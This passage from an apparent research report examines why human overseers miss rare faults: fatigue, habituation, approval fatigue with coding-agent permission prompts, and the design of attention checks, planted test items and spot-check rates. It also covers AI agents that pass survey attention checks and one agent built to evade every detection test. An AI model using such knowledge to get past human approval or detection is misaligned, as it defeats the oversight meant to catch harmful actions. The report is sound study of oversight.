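The careful evaluator in this report's first table condemned 8 of 10 faulty cases and 8 of 90 sound ones, a sensitivity of 2.2. The careless evaluator approved every second case without reading it and condemned 4 faulty cases and 4 sound ones, a sensitivity of 1.4. The careless evaluator's measured threshold was also higher, at 0.98 against 0.25, even though this evaluator demanded no extra evidence in the cases they did read. Therefore, only if sensitivity holds steady is a rise in the measured threshold good evidence that the evaluator's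 actual threshold has changed.

Sensitivity holds fairly steady. Caruso and colleagues combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found that the threshold was 1.80 standard deviations higher when targets were rare, a very large difference. Sensitivity was 0.13 standard deviations lower, with a margin of error from 0.37 lower to 0.11 higher. Small studies found larger shifts in the threshold than big ones, perhaps because small studies with weak results went unpublished, so the true average shift may be smaller. People probably do search a little less when targets are rare, but a higher threshold seems to cause most of the extra misses.

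Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, offer a different explanation, concluding that mind wandering accounts for much of the prevalence effect, though not all of it. They analyzed data from 60 people who each searched 1,420 displays for a letter T among Ls. The T appeared in 10% of displays for some people and 50% for others. After one in four searches, the researchers asked whether the person had just been thinking about the task. People missed more targets when their minds had wandered. Once the researchers accounted for mind wandering, the rarity of the targets usually added little to their predictions of misses.

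Two of their own results count against this conclusion. Mind wandering came with more false alarms, but people searching for rare targets raised fewer. A higher threshold, unlike mind wandering, would explain that reduction. Also, rarity clearly increased reports of mind wandering only for displays that contained a target. People can't know whether a display contains a target before they look, so rarity should have increased mind wandering equally before both kinds of display. Perhaps people who had just found a target were more inclined to say they had been concentrating.

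Other misses are closer to slips of the hand. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, found that people sometimes noticed a rare target just after giving the usual answer, and could correct the mistake if given the chance. A developer who has approved dozens of harmless commands might approve a harmful one in the same way, and notice the danger only once it was running. A short delay before the command ran would leave time to cancel. This wouldn't help someone who never noticed the danger, and later researchers have found the prevalence effect hard to reduce.

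Rewards help somewhat. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports that people found rare targets faster and more accurately when rewards were unequal than when they were equal. But when reward and rarity conflicted, rarity had the stronger influence.

### When feedback makes people miss more

Showing evaluators whether each verdict was right can make them miss more rare faults. In the meta-analysis by Caruso and colleagues, rarity raised the threshold by about one standard deviation more in studies that gave feedback after every search than in studies that gave none. When targets are rare, nearly all the feedback confirms that no target was present, so people learn not to expect one.

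The studies in that comparison differed in other ways too, but Caruso and colleagues cite experiments on cancer cells and road hazards that varied the feedback directly and found the same pattern. Without feedback, people who sort items into categories sometimes shift in the opposite direction and begin to include borderline items as clear examples become rare.

A visible consequence can therefore weaken oversight if it nearly always confirms that approval was right. In a simulated mammography task, by contrast, feedback that exaggerated how many cancers people had missed made them too ready to report cancer. Planting known faults among the real cases would also change what evaluators expect, but without misleading them about their mistakes.

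### Inspectors late in the day

"Audit fatigue" often means that an organization faces so many audits that its staff start to treat them as a formality. This can reduce the quality of the evidence an auditor receives, but it is a different problem from auditors getting tired.

Ibanez and Toffel (*Assessing the Quality of Quality Assessment*, 2017) studied tiredness in auditors using thousands of food-safety inspections of restaurants and similar businesses. Inspectors cited 3.15% fewer violations with each additional inspection in a day. They cited 5.07% fewer when an inspection might keep them past their usual finishing time.

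At the first of those rates, an inspector would find about 9% fewer violations on the fourth visit of the day than on the first. Ibanez and Toffel's *Online Supplement to How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment* describes a sample of 12,017 inspections with an average of 2.4 violations each, so a 9% reduction would mean about one fewer violation for every four or five visits.

Tiredness may not explain all of this. An inspector who wants to get home has a reason to hurry even when rested, because careful work is then a greater burden in the sense of the earlier inequality. The inspector might search less or leave minor violations uncited, and we can't tell which from the number of citations.

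The declines also depend on Ibanez and Toffel's statistical adjustments for other differences between inspections. In the raw data, the number of violations has almost no correlation with the time an inspector has already spent inspecting that day (0.01) or with the risk of finishing late (−0.01). Ibanez and Toffel did rule out one alternative explanation, that inspectors leave cleaner establishments until later in the day.

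Tiredness does not always make people lenient, either. Ibanez and Toffel cite a study of eight judges who became more likely to deny parole as they decided more cases in a day, a tendency that a food break reduced. Unless the weaker cases came later, the judges were turning to the easier choice, which was to keep the prisoner in prison. For an inspector, the easier choice is to overlook a violation rather than document it, and for a developer facing a permission prompt, it is to approve.

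Finding faults had the opposite effect to tiredness. Each violation an inspector cited at one establishment raised the number cited at the next by 1.51%. Inspectors also cited more violations after visiting an establishment whose record had worsened, but not fewer after visiting one whose record had improved. A poor result at one establishment may make inspectors look harder at the next, or lower their threshold for citing what they see.

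*How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment*, the published version of the study, estimates that inspectors would detect 11% more violations if the effects of the daily schedule disappeared and the effects of earlier findings doubled. Because the estimate combines both changes, a manager who only shortened inspectors' days could not expect the full 11%.

### Reviewers who get used to AI-written code

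Unlike tiredness, habituation may not go away after a night's sleep, so it could make reviewers less careful over months. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 11,429 reviews by 400 people over about seven months. Coding agents had written the pull requests (proposed changes to a software project) that these people reviewed. Between each person's earlier and later reviews, the share of approvals rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and the share of requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. Comments on specific lines of code fell by 22% between the first tenth of people's reviews and the last tenth.

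Yu and colleagues think habituation is more likely than a justified increase in trust, because the reviewers whose approvals rose most also tended to reduce their comments most. But if the agents' code had improved, reviewers who read every line as closely as before would also have approved more and commented less, because they would have found fewer problems. The researchers acknowledge that they had no direct measure of the code's quality and that the agents received updates during the study.

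The other comparisons don't settle whether reviewers became more lenient or the agents improved. Approvals of human-written code in the same projects fell, so reviewers were not becoming more lenient about everything, but the same pattern would appear if the agents had improved. Approvals depended more on how many reviews a person had done than on the date, which suggests that the reviewers had changed, but experience and date advance together for any one reviewer, so their effects are hard to separate. The average also hides large differences between reviewers, since 52% became more likely to approve and 28% became less likely. A convincing test would give the same faulty code to new and experienced reviewers.

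Participants in the study by Salerno and colleagues said they had become less careful over time and clicked through familiar prompts. The researchers warn that software that learns from past approvals which actions to allow could mistake this habit for a preference.

Other users stop reviewing altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had set the agent to act without asking. That is a deliberate choice, and the users who made it may not have been tired or inattentive.

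### One dangerous command among many prompts

The companies that make coding agents call the problem approval fatigue. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* uses the term to mean that people stop paying close attention to what they are approving. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the AI company Perplexity regard approval fatigue as a core vulnerability. The term covers both habituation and tiredness, so its use does not show which one is causing the inattention.

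In Anthropic's test with 1,053 paid testers, described at the start of this report, 13.6% stopped the dangerous command. The share was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic also gave the same commands to its auto mode, in which a classifier, not a person, reviews them. Auto mode blocked 89%, regardless of session length.

Even early in a session, the testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands. The long run of harmless prompts can explain at most the increase from 83% to 95%, so most of their failures must have had other causes.

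The prompts may not have caused all of that increase either. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late rates come from different people. Anthropic does not say whether the command appeared at a random moment. If it did not, testers who clicked through prompts quickly may have been more likely to reach 50 before it appeared, and they may have been careless from the start.

Even if the prompts caused the decline, tiredness, habituation or a learned expectation that danger is rare could each explain it. Giving some testers a break halfway through would test for tiredness. Showing others an odd-looking but harmless prompt just before the dangerous one would test for habituation. Comparing refusals of harmless commands early and late would help show whether testers were reading less or demanding stronger evidence.

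The 13.6% figure is not a reliable estimate for developers at work, because the study had no comparison group with anything real to lose. Developers might catch more, since they have more reason to protect their own code than a test environment and know better what could damage it. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, though not on what, and this could have made them more careful than usual.

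Anthropic examined real work sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The stakes were real, but the users had chosen the mode themselves. If they preferred manual approval for risky work, the manual sessions would contain more harm even if people reviewed commands as well as auto mode's classifier did.

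Anthropic published these results in an article announcing that auto mode would become the default for many users, so it was arguing for auto mode over human approval. Independent researchers should repeat the test with real projects. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. In an earlier article, it reported that the classifier had missed 17% of a small set of 52 real actions in which an agent overstepped its instructions.

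### Why people reject more plans than commands

In ordinary use, people reject 3% of Claude Code's permission prompts but 39% of its plans, which outline the work before the agent starts. Anthropic sees this as a sign that people scrutinize plans more. They may well do so, but the rates don't measure scrutiny, because plans and commands differ in how often they deserve rejection. A user may reject a safe plan to ask for one closer to what they wanted, while most commands are routine. If 39% of plans and 3% of commands were unsuitable, a user who read everything closely would produce the same rates.

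Plans are also easier to judge. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares how agents ask for approval and finds that plans and previews of file changes give people the most information, while most permission prompts show only a one-line command. To compare attention fairly, an experimenter could put the same dangerous step in a plan for some people and in a permission prompt for others, and explain it equally well in both.

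The rejection rate for commands also leaves out many users. Anthropic found that 62% had at some point turned prompts off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions began with prompts turned off. The people who still answer prompts may be more patient than other users, or may not have changed their settings.

If more prompts do reduce attention, asking people less often could be safer. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues this using a mathematical model of a reviewer who tires, not an experiment on people. In the model, sending the reviewer more actions can eventually let more harm through.

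To illustrate with Anthropic's figures, suppose a filter sends a reviewer few prompts but misses half of all dangerous commands. A fresh reviewer who stops 17% of the dangerous commands the filter catches will stop 8.5% of the total. A reviewer who sees every command, and has tired enough to stop only 5% of the dangerous ones, does worse. More than nine in ten dangerous commands would run under either arrangement, so fewer prompts alone would not make human approval a reliable safeguard.

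### Programmers who checked and were still wrong

People can also miss faults while checking in good faith. For *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) first interviewed 12 regular AI users, who matched their scrutiny to what they thought was at stake. One would not use an AI's output directly for a high-priority task but accepted it more readily for minor ones. Another checked at first and stopped once the system seemed to be doing a good job. A third started checking again after an AI cited an article that did not exist.

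The researchers then gave 36 people with at least basic programming skills six short tasks to complete with a coding agent. In two tasks, the agent's code was correct. In two, it had a defect that made the supplied tests fail. In the other two, it had a silent defect, which the tests did not reveal. One silent defect left refunds out of a customer's bill. The instructions warned participants that the tests covered only basic functions.

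Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with usable results, or 39%. In 79% of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. In 65 of the 71 cases they did more than run the supplied tests, but in 23 of those the extra checks were generic, such as rerunning an example or asking the agent to check its own code. In 35 cases participants produced evidence that exposed the defect, but in five of those they did not recognize what it meant.

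Skill mattered as well as effort. Beginners fixed 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes where they didn't. Some of the extra time must have gone into repairing the code, so the difference in time spent looking was smaller. Low stakes may also have reduced their effort. One participant said that "these tasks felt low stakes" and so seemed to need less work.

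Rarity can't explain these misses, because four of the six tasks contained a defect. Tiredness probably doesn't explain them either, since participants fixed 28% of silent defects in the first three tasks and 51% in the last three. Between the two rounds, they saw how their first three solutions had performed. One participant said that learning of an unexpected failure made them check more thoroughly. Unlike most feedback in searches for rare targets, these results showed people what they had missed.

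The improvement may also have come from practice, because every participant saw the results. In the second round, participants recognized the defect more often, but they were no more likely to make extra checks and their confidence hardly changed.

Scrutiny may also lapse quickly after a warning. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task with failing tests, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. That would be very fast habituation, but the lower figure comes from only six people. The defects also varied greatly in difficulty, with participants fixing one 8% of the time and another 75%. The researchers still found a difference after adjusting for this, but they call the result suggestive. Overall, participants fixed 39% of silent defects before a visible failure and 40% after one, so a single warning did not produce a lasting improvement.

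## Attention checks and planted items

Employers and researchers often check whether evaluators are being careful by mixing in questions whose answers they already know. An attention check serves only to show whether the respondent is reading. A planted item looks like ordinary work, as the dangerous command in Anthropic's test did.

| Device | Sample item | What a wrong answer suggests |
| --- | --- | --- |
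| Hidden instruction | A long question about sports, with a sentence telling readers to ignore the list and click the title | The person skimmed the instructions |
| Easy question | "Type only the highlighted word" | The person barely looked, or made a slip |
| Impossible claim | "Have you ever visited the International Space Station?" | The person says yes to everything, or lies to qualify for paid surveys |
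| Repeated question | The same two chatbot answers an hour later, in the opposite order | The person is guessing, or has no settled opinion |
| Planted item | A user pastes in a medicine leaflet and asks for the dose, and the better-written of two answers gets it wrong | The person did not compare the answers with the leaflet |

An attention check catches labelers who don't read, but not one who reads both chatbot answers in full and then picks the better-written one without thinking. The planted item in the last row would catch that labeler. A labeler can also miss a planted item for lack of skill, so these items measure effort best when they contain everything a careful person needs, as the leaflet does here.

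Repeated questions are the hardest attention check to interpret, because even careful people can miss something on one viewing and find it on another, as in the image-search studies by Wolfe and colleagues.

### Who fails an attention check

Oppenheimer, Meyvis and Davidenko (2009) developed the hidden instruction in *Instructional manipulation checks*. Their paper version included an instruction to write "I read the instructions" on the page instead of answering. Among unsupervised students with no plans to study psychology, 28.7% failed the check, compared with 14.0% of similar students with a supervisor present. The failure rate was 17.5% among students considering a psychology major or minor, who had more reason to take the survey seriously. The researchers did not assign students to these groups at random, but a measure of effort ought to show this pattern.

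Some people fail even simple attention checks. In one check, more than 1,000 students saw a scale from 1 to 9 with no question attached, along with instructions to click a small blue circle instead. About 7% of them clicked the scale.

To find out whether failing a check predicts carelessness elsewhere, Oppenheimer and colleagues asked 213 people how much they would pay for a cold soda on a hot beach. The question was the same for everyone except for a few words saying that the soda came from either a fancy resort or a run-down grocery store. People who passed a later check offered $3.04 for the resort's soda and $2.05 for the store's. Those who failed, 46% of the sample, offered $2.43 and $3.05, a difference that could be chance given how widely their answers varied. With everyone included, the effect of the resort disappeared.

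People who failed the attention check finished in 153 seconds on average, compared with 191 for those who passed, but the two groups rated their own motivation about equally (5.5 and 5.6 out of 9). Asking evaluators whether they are trying is therefore a poor substitute for testing whether they are paying attention.

### Whether checks make people more careful

In their second experiment, Oppenheimer and colleagues put the check first and made anyone who failed repeat it until they passed. Of 144 people, 50 failed at first. Of those, 35 passed on the second attempt, and all had passed by the fifth. These 50 then offered $3.23 for the resort's soda and $2.13 for the store's, close to the $2.96 and $2.02 offered by people who had passed immediately. So most of the careless respondents could do the task properly once the repeated check made them read.

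The experiment had no randomly chosen group that skipped the check, so the evidence for improvement comes from comparing its participants with a different group in the first experiment. The retries also both forced people to slow down and showed them that someone was watching for carelessness. An employer who wants to know which effect mattered could force a pause on some labelers and tell others about the checks.

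An attention check seems to do less for people who would have passed it anyway. In *Prior exposure to instructional manipulation*, Hauser and colleagues (2016) put a check, in the form of a hidden instruction, either before or after survey questions whose answers are known to shift with context, partly because people take shortcuts. The shifts were about the same size either way, and the study was large enough that it would probably have detected a modest difference. Earlier experiments had found that a check did change how people approached reasoning problems. Judging an AI's code may be more like a reasoning problem than a survey question, but neither kind of experiment tested evaluators who work for hours.

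Checks could also backfire by insulting careful people or suggesting that carelessness is normal. Oppenheimer and colleagues raised this worry, but had received no complaints from their hundreds of participants.

### The cost of discarding people

Excluding everyone who fails an attention check can improve the data even when it removes almost half the sample. In the first soda experiment, the answers of people who failed had about seven times the variance of the other answers, so excluding them gave a clearer result despite the smaller sample.

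But exclusion can also remove good respondents. *The Signature Emotions of a Happy Life* describes a survey that asked people to type the highlighted word "fiSH" with matching capitals. The researchers excluded 69 of 509 participants for a wrong or blank answer to this question. Those excluded could have included attentive people whose phones corrected the capitals.

*No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (Mercer, 2026) tested larger-scale screening for the Pew Research Center on 11,114 respondents. The survey asked whether they used a made-up social media platform called Fizzypress, had recently received payments from a government agency that closed in 1920, had visited the International Space Station, or had served on a rare type of icebreaker. Eighteen percent said yes to at least one question.

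Removing people who said yes to a trap question cut the share who answered yes to at least 10 of 15 other questions from 7% to 1%. Some of this drop was to be expected, because anyone who says yes to everything will also say yes to a trap question. Written answers are a more independent test, and the share that were gibberish, irrelevant or otherwise suspect fell from 12% to 7%. A commercial screening system lowered that share to 5%, but would have removed 48% of the sample.

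Successfully screening out bogus respondents made one estimate slightly worse. The survey overestimated Democratic support, and the bogus respondents had partly offset that error because they tended to say they had voted for Donald Trump, who had just won the presidential election.

A company that collects preference labels has another reason to be cautious about discarding labelers, because doing so changes whose preferences count. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, warns that harder checks could filter out less educated people and non-native speakers. Making people retry, as in the second soda experiment, keeps them in the sample. Retries make the most sense for people who misread an instruction and little sense for people who lie about who they are.

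### Visible gold

Crowdwork companies use the term "gold questions" for planted items with known answers. They usually keep these questions hidden and use the results to score workers. With visible gold, workers learn right after answering that the question was a test and what the right answer was.

In *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help*, Hettiachchi, Schaekermann and colleagues studied a job in which some items take far more work than others. Mechanical Turk workers had to draw a box around every face in photographs containing 1 to 14 faces. The researchers scored each box by dividing the area it shared with the correct box by the total area the two covered, and they scored a missed face as zero. Under ordinary conditions, quality fell as the number of faces rose.

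The researchers then tried several standard ways of improving quality, keeping the average pay at 4 cents per face.

| Method | Average score (%) |
| --- | --- |
| Ordinary task, with one rate for up to 7 faces and another for 8 or more | 73.7 |
| Visible gold on one image in five | 75.5 |
| Small tasks of up to three faces, which other workers had marked with dots | 71.7 |
| The same, with dots taken from the answer key | 67.5 |
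| Pay set in advance by the number of faces | 69.1 |
| A few cents in advance and a bonus for each correct face | 59.5 |
| Several workers in turn adding to the same image | 55.6 |

Only visible gold did better than the ordinary task. The bonus may have failed because workers had to trust a stranger to pay most of their earnings afterwards. When pay depended on the number of faces, workers chose the crowded, better-paid images first.

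The feedback screen showed workers how many faces they had missed, how many of their boxes matched no face, and how accurate each remaining box was. It also showed the correct boxes beside their own. In an improved version, the tests came often at first and then less often, and a banner showed workers their running score. High scores earned a bonus. A worker who failed a test got another one immediately, and the system blocked anyone who failed three in a row with a low enough average. The score rose to 79.3%, with most of the gain on the crowded images.

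It isn't clear that visible gold made people try harder. Workers spent 168 seconds per image with it, in both the basic and improved versions, and 183 seconds without it. They may have learned what a good box looked like and so worked faster and better. Careless workers may also have left, since many people quit after a few images when they encountered the tests, and the improved version removed some of the worst performers. Quality held steady over time with regular tests and declined without them, which could reflect either sustained effort or the departure of careless workers.

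Only 24 workers in the comparison did the ordinary task, so a few prolific ones could have moved the average, and the statistical tests also treated their many submissions as independent. A larger experiment could show some workers only their score and others only the correct boxes. If the score alone improved workers' performance, motivation would be the more likely explanation.

### Fictional weapons in real baggage

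Airports have used a similar method, threat image projection, for decades. It inserts a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife into the image of a passenger's bag. Hofer and Schwaninger write in *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance* that the screener gets a message after detecting the fictional threat, failing to respond in time, or raising an alarm when there was no projection.

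Projection makes screeners see threats more often. Real bombs are so rare that most screeners may never see one. At the airport Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues studied in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, the system was set to put a fictional threat in 2.9% of bags, or about one in 35. Research on rare targets suggests that screeners should then need less evidence to stop a bag. But one in 35 is still rare, so projection probably removes only part of the problem.

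Planting fictional bombs also changes the feedback screeners get. In most experiments with rare targets, feedback keeps confirming that nothing was there. Screeners get no message when they correctly clear an ordinary bag, but they find out at once when they miss a fictional bomb.

The design also spares screeners from having to decide whether a threat is real, because they press the same button either way. If the threat was fictional, the system removes it and the screener looks at the bag again; otherwise, staff inspect the bag further. A screener who suspects a test still does the right thing. A planted command for a coding agent could work the same way, with the developer learning that it was planted only after refusing it.

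There is better evidence on whether projection measures screeners' detection than on whether it improves their detection. Buser and colleagues analyzed about 1.2 million projections shown to 728 screeners over four years. They compared the screeners' scores with the results of nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners who detected more projected threats also did better in the covert tests. Earlier, Mitroff and colleagues had found a moderate correlation in one dataset and none in another.

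All the screeners worked with projection, so this comparison can't show how they would have done without it. In a test plan for the US aviation authority, Maguire and Dunn asked directly whether projection improves and maintains the detection of explosives. Researchers could answer that at a modern airport by randomly varying the projection rate between checkpoints and comparing covert test results.

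The score is also incomplete because, with the usual kind of projection, it measures only the share of fictional threats detected. A screener could raise it by treating every bag as suspicious. Some systems, mostly for checked baggage, instead show stored images of whole bags, so airports can include harmless bags in the tests and measure false alarms too.

### Tests that people recognize

Planted items stop working as intended when people can tell them apart from real work. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) asked 51 professional screeners to rate 600 projected images. After correction for the mix of images in the sample, 34% looked unrealistic. Some threats seemed to pass through another object, such as the heel of a shoe. Others were in implausible hiding places, such as a gun on top of a small purse.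 The problem affected 65% of images with the threat among loose items in a tray, but only 8% of those with the threat in a bag.

Screeners could look for signs of projection instead of weapons, and their scores would overstate how well they detect real threats. Suppose a screener catches 90% of threats when searching carefully and 50% otherwise, and searches carefully only after noticing something artificial. If half of the fictional threats have a telltale flaw, the screener will score 70% on the tests while catching 50% of real threats. In terms of the earlier inequality, the screener knows that *p*, the chance of a check, is high for some bags and close to zero for the rest.

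Crowdworkers can also flag gold questions, and browser plugins may then warn other workers before they start, according to Hettiachchi and colleagues. Visible gold makes flagging easier because it identifies each test. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* reports that people use social networks to exchange tips on infiltrating paid surveys, and buy and sell Mechanical Turk accounts on Facebook.

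Replacing tests regularly limits the damage from workers learning to recognize them. The airport studied by Buser and colleagues replaced at least 10% of its projected images a year, which may be enough when each threat appears in a different bag every time. A labeling company that reuses whole items would need to replace them much faster. It could also reveal some of its gold questions for training and keep others hidden for measurement. If workers scored higher on the hidden questions than on real work that a trusted reviewer had rechecked, that would suggest they had learned to recognize the tests.

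### AI tools that answer for the worker

Attention checks are based on the assumption that anyone who reads and follows an instruction is a person paying attention. Westwood built an AI respondent to show that this assumption is no longer safe. A program passed each survey question to OpenAI's o4-mini, now an old model, along with an invented person's age, education, income and earlier answers. Across 6,000 trials of 20 kinds of attention check, the AI respondent made 10 errors, a pass rate of 99.8%. It never claimed to have done something impossible. When asked to do things that are easy for AI and hard for people, such as reciting the US Constitution exactly, it declined 97.7% of the time. Each survey cost about 5 cents to complete and might pay $1.50.

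The program could also imitate human typing and mouse movements, but Westwood skipped that step in the main trials to save time. Those trials therefore show that AI can answer the questions, but they don't test whether its behavior on the page would pass for human.

Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, object that finishing one survey is much easier than keeping an account undetected on a managed platform. Two of the five have a competing interest, since one works for the survey platform Prolific and another used to advise it. But their distinction matters, because the checks that expose a program working alone may not expose a person using a program for help.

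*Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (Zhang, Walatka and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence so far on how common AI respondents are. The researchers gave a survey with 12 detection tests to AI agents, to users of seven online platforms, and to 211 people whom they observed in person. Five of the tests, none of them ordinary attention checks, caught many of the agents and almost none of the people observed in person. The most effective test flagged typed answers that appeared too quickly, too evenly or with too few keystrokes. The others included a harder version of the tasks that suit AI better than people, and instructions in transparent text that only a program would read.

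Only 2.4% of the verified people failed any of the five tests. On the platforms, the share ranged from 6.0% on Prolific to 41.0% on Mechanical Turk. Prolific's rate was not significantly different from that of the verified people. Some who failed may have been people who pasted in text or looked up answers. Even so, Rothschild and colleagues seem right about the better-managed platforms and too optimistic about online surveys in general.

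When designers had not seen the tests in advance, the tests caught every agent that worked alone, including those using an enhanced version of Westwood's instructions. One designer with full knowledge of the tests built an agent that escaped detection every time. It cost $6.23 to run per survey, which paid $1, and took 22.5 minutes, compared with about 8 for people. Zhang and colleagues therefore advise researchers to vary their tests and keep developing new ones. They also warn that their tests may miss people who use AI to improve their own answers.

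Human participants who use AI to answer questions may be a more common problem than AI agents. In a pilot study on Prolific, described in *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research*, 45% of participants tried to copy or paste on a page with an open-ended question. That is far more than the 6% who failed the tests for AI agents, but copying doesn't prove that someone used AI, since they might have wanted to translate a phrase.

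Labeling work is harder to protect than surveys in one respect, because a preference label takes a single click and leaves no typing to analyze. A company could ask labelers to type a short reason for some of their choices, though it would have to pay for the extra time. It could also hide instructions in transparent text beside the chatbot answers to catch labelers who hand the whole page to an AI agent. It would need to remove that text before training.

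Planted items with a right answer offer little protection against AI-generated answers, because a capable AI will often get them right. A company that needs boxes drawn around faces may not mind if an AI drew them. But a company that wants to record what people prefer will be training its chatbot on another AI's preferences, even though every quality score looks excellent. The tests that worked for Zhang and colleagues relied on AI behaving differently from people, rather than performing worse. A company could apply the same principle by planting pairs of answers where most people choose one and AI models choose the other.

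## How often to spot-check: peer grading and contracts for labelers

An employer can ask someone trusted to re-judge a sample of the real cases an evaluator has judged, instead of planting items with known answers. Evaluators can't recognize these spot checks, because the cases are ordinary work. But repeating the work is expensive, so employers need to know how few checks will keep evaluators careful.

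Much of the research on this question comes from peer grading, in which students grade one another's work and staff regrade only some of it. Peer grading lets teachers assign more essays than they could grade themselves, but reading an essay properly takes time students could spend on their own homework, and an accurate grade mainly benefits the author.

### What students do when nobody checks their grading

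*CrowdGrader* (de Alfaro and Shavlovsky, 2013) describes a tool that combines several students' grades for each piece of homework into one consensus grade, using estimates of how accurately each student grades. Teachers can also give students a review grade for coming close to the consensus, which rewards agreement even when the consensus is wrong.

In *Incentives for Truthful Peer Grading* (2015), de Alfaro, Shavlovsky and Polychronopoulos describe a class of 83 students who used a peer-grading tool for 27 assignments, grading five submissions each time. Many of the early submissions deserved top grades. Over time, more students gave every submission the top grade, and 60% did so by the 13th assignment. They saved time and got high review grades because they agreed with each other, while students who graded honestly got low review grades for disagreeing. The share giving only top grades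 fell sharply when the instructor announced a procedure to penalize the practice, and rose again when the procedure didn't work.

CrowdGrader later let staff grade some submissions and compared students' grades with staff grades where possible. Before this change, 24.3% of students across many classes gave top grades to everything they reviewed. The share was 11.3% on 31 assignments where staff also graded. De Alfaro and colleagues conclude that collusion effectively ceased, because when instructors regraded work that had received these top grades, their own grades were within 10% of the top grade in 73.3% of cases. But more than a quarter of the regraded top grades were still clearly too high, and there is no comparable figure from before the change. Instructors also chose whether to use the option, so their classes may have differed in other ways.

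Wright, Thornton and Leyton-Brown (2015), in *Mechanical TA*, describe a peer grading system used in a course where about 70 students wrote short weekly essays. Students begin as supervised reviewers. A teaching assistant marks every review they write, and the assistant's grade for the essay replaces theirs. Students who review well become independent, so their grades count and they get full marks for each review unless an assistant checks it. The assistants check some essays at random and every essay with a grade of 80% or more, so students can't safely avoid work by giving everyone high grades.

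Independent students wrote clearly better reviews than supervised ones, though they faced fewer checks. Students had to review well to become independent, so this doesn't show that people work well with little checking. But in the 2013 course, only one student lapsed badly enough to return to supervision, and every student was independent by the end. In 2011, when the standard for independence was lower, checks and appeals sent many students back to supervision.

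Patchan, Schunn and Clark (2017), in *Accountability in peer assessment*, tried to vary whether 287 students' reviewing grades depended on the consistency of their ratings, the helpfulness of their comments, or both. Only 30% of the students understood which applied to them, so the researchers compared students by what they believed. Those who thought helpfulness counted wrote more comments, including more criticisms and solutions. Their ratings were also more consistent than those of students who thought consistency counted. Perhaps having to explain a grade makes people read more closely, or perhaps conscientious students were more likely to assume that helpfulness mattered. The students' confusion is also a problem for such grading schemes, because a reward can't motivate people who don't know about it.

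### The lowest rate of checking that works

Suppose evaluators take no pride in the work and don't care about the outcome. The effort inequality from earlier then reduces to *p* × *g* × *R* ≥ *c*, so the employer must check at least this share of verdicts:

*p* ≥ *c* / (*g* × *R*)

In the labeling example, care costs £0.25 and raises accuracy by 20 percentage points. If a labeler earns £10 for being right when checked, the company must check 0.25 / (0.2 × 10) = 12.5% of verdicts, or one in eight. The company can check fewer verdicts if it offers a bigger reward.

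| Reward for being right when checked | Lowest rate of checking |
| --- | --- |
| £20 | One verdict in 16 |
| £10 | One in eight |
| £5 | One in four |
| £2.50 | One in two |
| £1.25 | Every verdict |

The company pays the same amount in bonuses on average in every row, because *p* × *R* is always £1.25. A careful labeler who is right 80% of the time earns an average bonus of £1.00 per verdict, and a careless one who is right 60% of the time earns £0.75. The £0.25 difference exactly compensates for the extra effort of being careful. A larger reward therefore saves the checker time but doesn't reduce the company's spending on bonuses, and it makes labelers' pay less predictable.

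If the most a company can pay or withhold for a checked verdict is less than £1.25, even checking every verdict won't make care worthwhile for labelers. Teachers face a similar limit, because peer reviewing can count for only so much of a course grade. Mechanical TA partly gets around this by letting an assistant who finds a poor review go back and mark the student's earlier ones, which puts more at stake in each check. An employer that has reached its limit could also, for example, give labelers better tools to make care easier or pay them for the time it takes.

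The company must check more verdicts if the checker also makes mistakes. Suppose there are two possible verdicts, and the labeler and the checker err independently. If the checker is right 90% of the time, care raises the labeler's chance of matching the checker by only 0.2 × (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.16, so the company must check 16% of verdicts instead of 12.5%. If the checker is right 80% of the time, the company must check 21%. Labelers paid to match a checker also have a reason to learn the checker's habits, including bad ones.

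An unreliable checker does the most damage when faults are rare. *Report-Sensitive Spot-Checking in Peer-Grading Systems* (Zarkoob, Fu and Leyton-Brown, 2019) analyzes a model in which evaluators earn a reward only when a check confirms their verdict. Careful evaluators then earn more only if they match the checker more often than evaluators who always give the most likely verdict. The table applies this condition to an evaluator and a checker who are each right 90% of the time, with the same £0.25 cost and £10 reward.

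| Share of cases that are faulty | Careful evaluator matches the checker | Evaluator who approves everything matches the checker | Lowest rate of checking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 82% | 50% | 8% |
| 20% | 82% | 74% | 31% |
| 10% | 82% | 82% | No rate works |

When one case in ten is faulty, someone who approves everything without reading it agrees with this checker as often as someone who works carefully. So neither more checks of the same kind nor a bigger reward would help.

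### Paying evaluators to agree

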